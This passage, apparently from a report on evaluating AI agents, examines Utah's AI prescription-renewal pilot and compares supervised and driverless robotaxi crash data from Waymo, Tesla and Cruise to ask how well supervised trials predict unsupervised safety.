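Doctronic must report any harm to patients' health "of which Participant becomes aware" that results from a renewal. The agreement doesn't require it to follow up with patients. If a blood thinner causes a haemorrhage six weeks after a renewal, the hospital may not know that an AI agent renewed the prescription, and Doctronic may never hear about it. The agreement also exempts the agent from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it, which could make the renewal harder to trace. The review described earlier found that most adverse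 drug reactions go unreported.

Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. Even if every injury had been discovered, zero injuries in fewer than 600 renewals would leave a 95% upper bound of at least 0.5% on the injury rate, and that bound would apply only to supervised renewals.

Outside testers also looked for ways to misuse the system. The office reported that they found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", but that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and blocked controlled substances. Ordinary use provides little evidence about the risk of misuse, as with attacks on the invoice agent.

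### The state's and the company's case

The state's strongest argument is that ordinary renewals are imperfect too. In its memorandum, the office points out that busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, and that telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and they may go without their medication if an AI can't renew it.

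Stopping a medicine can also do harm. Pavelle cites an estimate of 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. These figures support testing the service, but they don't show how many deaths it would prevent. The office wrote in its status update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

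The comparison with ordinary care also needs data that the pilot has not produced. The office could give physicians the full records for a random mixture of renewals by the agent and by ordinary clinics, and ask them to judge whether each was safe without knowing who approved it. If 2% of the agent's renewals and 4% of the clinics' were unsafe, the critics would have a much weaker case. The office concedes that some of its comparisons are incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, while the Doctronic agent relies on a written conversation.

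Doctronic's page about the programme, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, cites a study in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of physicians 99.2% of the time. The study covered 500 urgent-care consultations, and the company's co-founders were among its authors. The task was to diagnose and treat new complaints, so the result is only indirect evidence about renewing drugs for chronic conditions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks data on refills should have come first (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

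### The medical board and other critics

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. A short trial is especially likely to miss this kind of harm, because a patient whose blood pressure drug no longer works well may feel fine throughout the pilot and have a stroke two years later.

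The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable response to concerns about patient safety in phase one, but it did not settle the larger question of whether phase one data could justify sending later renewals without prior review. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

Academic critics have mostly asked for stronger evidence and clearer responsibility rather than a ban. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, wrote that the pilot deserved serious analysis, but she found little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation after deployment. Bressman proposes common standards that an AI system would have to meet before practising,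 as human doctors do. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions objected that public materials don't show that the agent can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't see.

The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the medical board to push for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also warned that human review would become occasional after the first cases.

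### The move to outside evaluators

By May, the state had started an independent review of Doctronic's results, which addressed part of Mello's criticism. Nonalgorithmic reported in November that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, were carrying out the review. The office now also requires outside evaluators to examine new proposals before it approves them.

The rules for the newer diagnosis and treatment pilots are stricter than Doctronic's original agreement. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Companies must report severe adverse events within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Outside auditors and academic health organisations also check decision logs with patients' identities removed.

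Independent reviewers have less reason than Doctronic's employees to approve a doubtful renewal. But if they see only the agent's log, they will also miss kidney disease that a patient didn't disclose. To measure how often renewals are unsafe, they would need patients' full medical records and a random sample that includes renewals the first physician approved. If they examined 300 such renewals and found no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate would be about 1%. They could also contact the same patients after 90 days and ask about side effects and hospital visits, which would reveal some harm that nobody had reported to the company.

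## Automated driving with and without a safety driver

Automated driving offers the best available test of whether supervised trials predict what happens once supervision ends. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, first ran its cars with a safety driver and then without one, partly in the same city. Miles are a natural measure of exposure, US companies must report crashes to the government, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. Utah's prescription pilot lacks most of these advantages.

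### The 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and required 95% confidence. If no deaths occur, the cars must drive 275 million miles. This is the zero-event bound again, 3 divided by the target rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

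No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, according to Fortune (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 350 million by early December. Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after opening its driverless service to the public, as Kalra and Paddock would have expected.

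Driving 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with three to about 711 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small to detect a difference. It combines them with serious-injury crashes, and its figures imply about three such crashes in total. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were fatal, the bound is 2.9. The human rate also covers roads unlike the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

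*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety beforehand. It instead examines how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. By the worst-prior formula described earlier, she needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate.

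### Why takeovers per mile did not measure safety

For years, the best-known public measure of progress was the number of miles driven per disengagement, which is when automated driving ends and a person takes over. California required companies testing with a safety driver to report their miles and safety-related disengagements each year, and journalists ranked the companies by the ratio.

A disengagement is an intervention, so the ratio had the same faults as a count of blocked payments. A company could also improve its ratio by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, though waiting longer might make the tests more dangerous.

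The disengagement rate also depends on what counts as a disengagement. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counted every disengagement in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, whatever the reason. It found that 27 of them, fewer than one in 1,000, would have led to any contact with another road user. There must therefore have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a recent Waymo figure of one per 60,000 miles. Better software could explain some of that gap, but a narrower definition probably explains much more.

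The same paper converts its figure into one potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This assumes that 2% to 8% of disengagements would have ended in a crash, at least 20 times the share that Waymo found with its broader definition. Nobody can know which share to use without investigating the takeovers.

California's reports also covered only testing in California. Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles there and Tesla 562 since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over, so the measure can't be compared with later data.

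### Simulating what the safety driver prevented

Schwall and colleagues at Waymo replayed each disengagement to estimate what the safety driver had prevented. They gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover and simulated its next few seconds of driving. They used the software version running at the time, because later versions had been improved using these events.

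If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, the researchers ran a second simulation that replaced the recorded path with a model of human braking and swerving. They did this because the other road user had reacted to the safety driver and might have reacted differently to the software. If the two still collided, the researchers estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

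| In 6.1 million miles with safety drivers | All contacts | Severe enough to deploy an airbag |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 19 (3.1 per million miles) | 2 (0.33 per million) |
| Estimate without the safety drivers | 46 (7.5 per million miles) | 7 (1.15 per million) |

By this estimate, the safety drivers prevented more than half of the contacts and most of the severe ones. The contacts include very minor events, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

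The result depends on the model of other people's behaviour, which Waymo built and keeps private. The model gives one response to each situation, although a real driver might be alert or looking at a phone. In one simulated crash, a car came towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road, and the researchers assumed that the other car's driver was impaired and would not have reacted. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated crashes might never have happened and that some events that were harmless in simulation might have ended in real crashes. They also did not simulate second impacts, and considered 6.1 million miles too few to estimate the rate of serious injuries.

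Waymo used such estimates to help decide when to release its cars. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company describes comparing estimated collision rates with those of human drivers, and says neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own.

### Waymo's crash rates without a driver

The latest driverless results cover five metropolitan areas. Each figure is the number of crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

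| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo reweights it toward the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Location makes a large difference, since the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

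The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles, as the Waymo figures do, rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using the crash figure would make an automated fleet look about 1.7 times as bad by comparison.

Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it multiplies the human injury rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The correction is a national average that may not fit each city, but Waymo's injury rate is below the human benchmark even without it. Waymo doesn't correct the other three outcomes.

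### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

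Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance at the overall rate. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark after 21 million miles in Austin. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent rules about which crashes are police-reportable could explain part of the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

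Streetsblog USA also objects that human drivers are far too low a standard, since some of them are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It can compare itself with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

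Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the result, but crashes per passenger trip are still higher than the rate per mile suggests.

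Crash statistics also leave out harms that don't involve a crash. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Such events rarely appear in the federal data, and they would not raise any rate in Waymo's table even if the delay caused a death.

### Did Waymo's supervised trial predict the driverless rate?

Waymo's driving in Phoenix allows a rough test of such estimates. Schwall and colleagues' figures for supervised driving in 2019 imply 1.15 airbag-level crashes per million miles without a safety driver, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.4. Waymo's driverless rate there is now 0.30, over 92 million miles, which is below that interval and makes the estimate almost four times too high. The uncorrected supervised rate of 0.33 was much closer, but it comes from only two crashes, so the match may be a coincidence.

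The error was concentrated in one type of crash. Five of the seven airbag-level events were collisions at junctions or driveways, mostly with a driver who failed to give way, and four of those five were simulated.

| Airbag-level crashes per million miles | Estimate from supervised miles | Driverless, all cities |
|---|---|---|
| At junctions and driveways | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Front-to-rear | 0.16 | 0.13 |
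| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 |

The front-to-rear estimate was close, although it comes from a single crash. Waymo's cars also rarely ran off the road by themselves, as predicted from the supervised data. The junction estimate was too high, perhaps because the software has improved since 2019 or because the simulated drivers avoided too few collisions. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, because Waymo has also changed its vehicles and its service area. For a safety decision, overestimating crashes is better than underestimating them, but it could also have delayed a service that prevents injuries.

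The first driverless miles with the same software should have been a cleaner test, but there were only 65,000 of them by September 2020. They included one crash, in which another car hit the Waymo from behind and its airbags deployed. Schwall and colleagues ended the period in September to include that crash, which gives a rate of about 15 crashes per million miles. Ending a trial at its first incident overestimates the rate on average.

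Early driverless data predicted later driverless data far better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. After 271 million miles, the reduction is 82%. The number of crashes rises as the fleet grows. In Los Angeles, it tripled while the rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

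### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The newest figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's newsletter analysis of crash reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By September 2026, the cars had crashed 19 times with monitors and 24 times without them.

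| | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to February 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 (estimated) | 17.5 (10–29) |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 12 (8–18) |

Fortune (2026) reported the first row in February, before the later monitored crashes. The table shows a lower crash rate after the monitors left, but the intervals overlap, and the software, cities and routes may have changed. Tesla hasn't published how often monitors intervened, so nobody outside the company can estimate what the cars would have done without them in the first period. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but without monthly mileage we can't tell whether the rate rose.

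Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on the benchmark. Using Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, Fortune calculated that the monitored cars crashed four times as often. Using a federal estimate of one every 500,000 miles, it calculated that they crashed eight times as often. Both figures may count different events from the reports on robotaxis, which can include very slight impacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than one mile per hour.

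For most of a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to redact every crash description. It released 17 descriptions in May, and most of those crashes were not the fault of the automated system, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The descriptions can change how serious an entry looks. A September report from Dallas listed a minor injury with hospitalization. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider later alleged that they had sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

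They also revealed interventions that caused harm. In two of the crashes with monitors on board, a remote operator was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Motorhead counts five such crashes by September, three of them after January. In four of the five, the operator took over after the car had stopped or couldn't continue. An analyst could blame the software for getting stuck or the operator for the collision. In two of the five reports, Tesla didn't list a remote operator in the field that records who was driving.

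Tesla's privately owned cars show how little a supervised crash rate can reveal about unsupervised driving. With a person supervising its "Full Self-Driving" software, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, according to EVXL. Its driverless robotaxis, which use a modified version of that software, have crashed about once every 83,000 miles. Different definitions of a crash and highway driving explain much of this gap, and millions of attentive owners could explain the rest. Owners choose when to use the software, so supervised and manual driving within Tesla's fleet cover different trips, although Tesla argues that comparing the two is the most statistically valid approach. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA about "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's claims.

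Outsiders can't easily resolve the dispute because, according to Electrek, Tesla still redacts the description, the software version and whether the road was within the approved area from virtually all its driver-assistance reports. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in these redacted records.

Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a new vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months (Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The four in driverless service happened at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour, while both injury crashes occurred in high-speed tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri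 İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The supervised driving was more dangerous here, so its injury rate would overstate the risk of the taxi service.

### Cruise and the effect of one crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company halted driverless operations across the country.

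The crash alone is weak evidence of Cruise's rate of serious injuries. If its cars had driven five million miles without a driver, one such crash would give a rate of 0.2 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 1.1. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39, well inside that range. IIHS found 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 but couldn't calculate a rate, because federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage.

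The details of the crash were more informative than the number of crashes. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably check where that person was before moving the car. Cruise's software misread the situation, and all 950 cars in the fleet had the same software until Cruise recalled them to change it. Before the recall, the fault could have recurred whenever a pedestrian ended up under one of the cars, a situation too rare to have appeared in testing.

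Cruise's reporting also gave regulators reason to doubt the rest of its record. California's regulator said that the company had not initially disclosed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left the dragging out too, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If an authority had assumed that a company reports 95% of its serious incidents and now thinks 50% is more realistic, an upper bound calculated from the same reports nearly doubles.

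### What carries over to software agents

The simplest lesson for developers of other AI agents is to publish separate figures for the amount of supervised and unsupervised use. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had provided its driverless mileage.

Waymo's experience also supports estimating each type of failure separately, since a single correction for all crashes would have hidden the large error at junctions. It supports a limited release after the supervised trial too, because the first 7 million driverless miles were a better guide to the next 264 million than the simulations were.

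Other advantages of driving are harder to reproduce with software agents. A left turn in 2026 is much like one in 2019, but users may give an agent tasks next year that nobody has thought of yet. Waymo's simulations had to predict only a few seconds of other people's behaviour, whereas simulating what would have happened if a blocked email to a supplier had been sent could require predicting a week of correspondence.

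A car can be on only one road at a time, which limits how quickly harm can spread. Waymo took years to drive its first 271 million miles. A widely used software agent could perform that many actions much faster. This would provide evidence sooner, but the agent could also repeat a fault thousands of times before anyone noticed. Software errors such as wrong ledger entries are also harder to notice than crashes.

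Even so, crash counts miss some failures. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's record of the petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes. A software company that counted only losses would miss similar warnings.

The driving comparisons also depend on public reporting systems that don't exist for most AI agents. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, including many that hurt nobody, and police records provide a human benchmark. But a June 2025 amendment changed the federal reporting rules (Waymo, 2025), so crash totals from before and after it aren't directly comparable. For most other agents, there is no such data to start from. No authority collects records of every wrong payment made by AI agents or by clerks, for example, so a company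 that wants a human benchmark would have to create its own comparison group.
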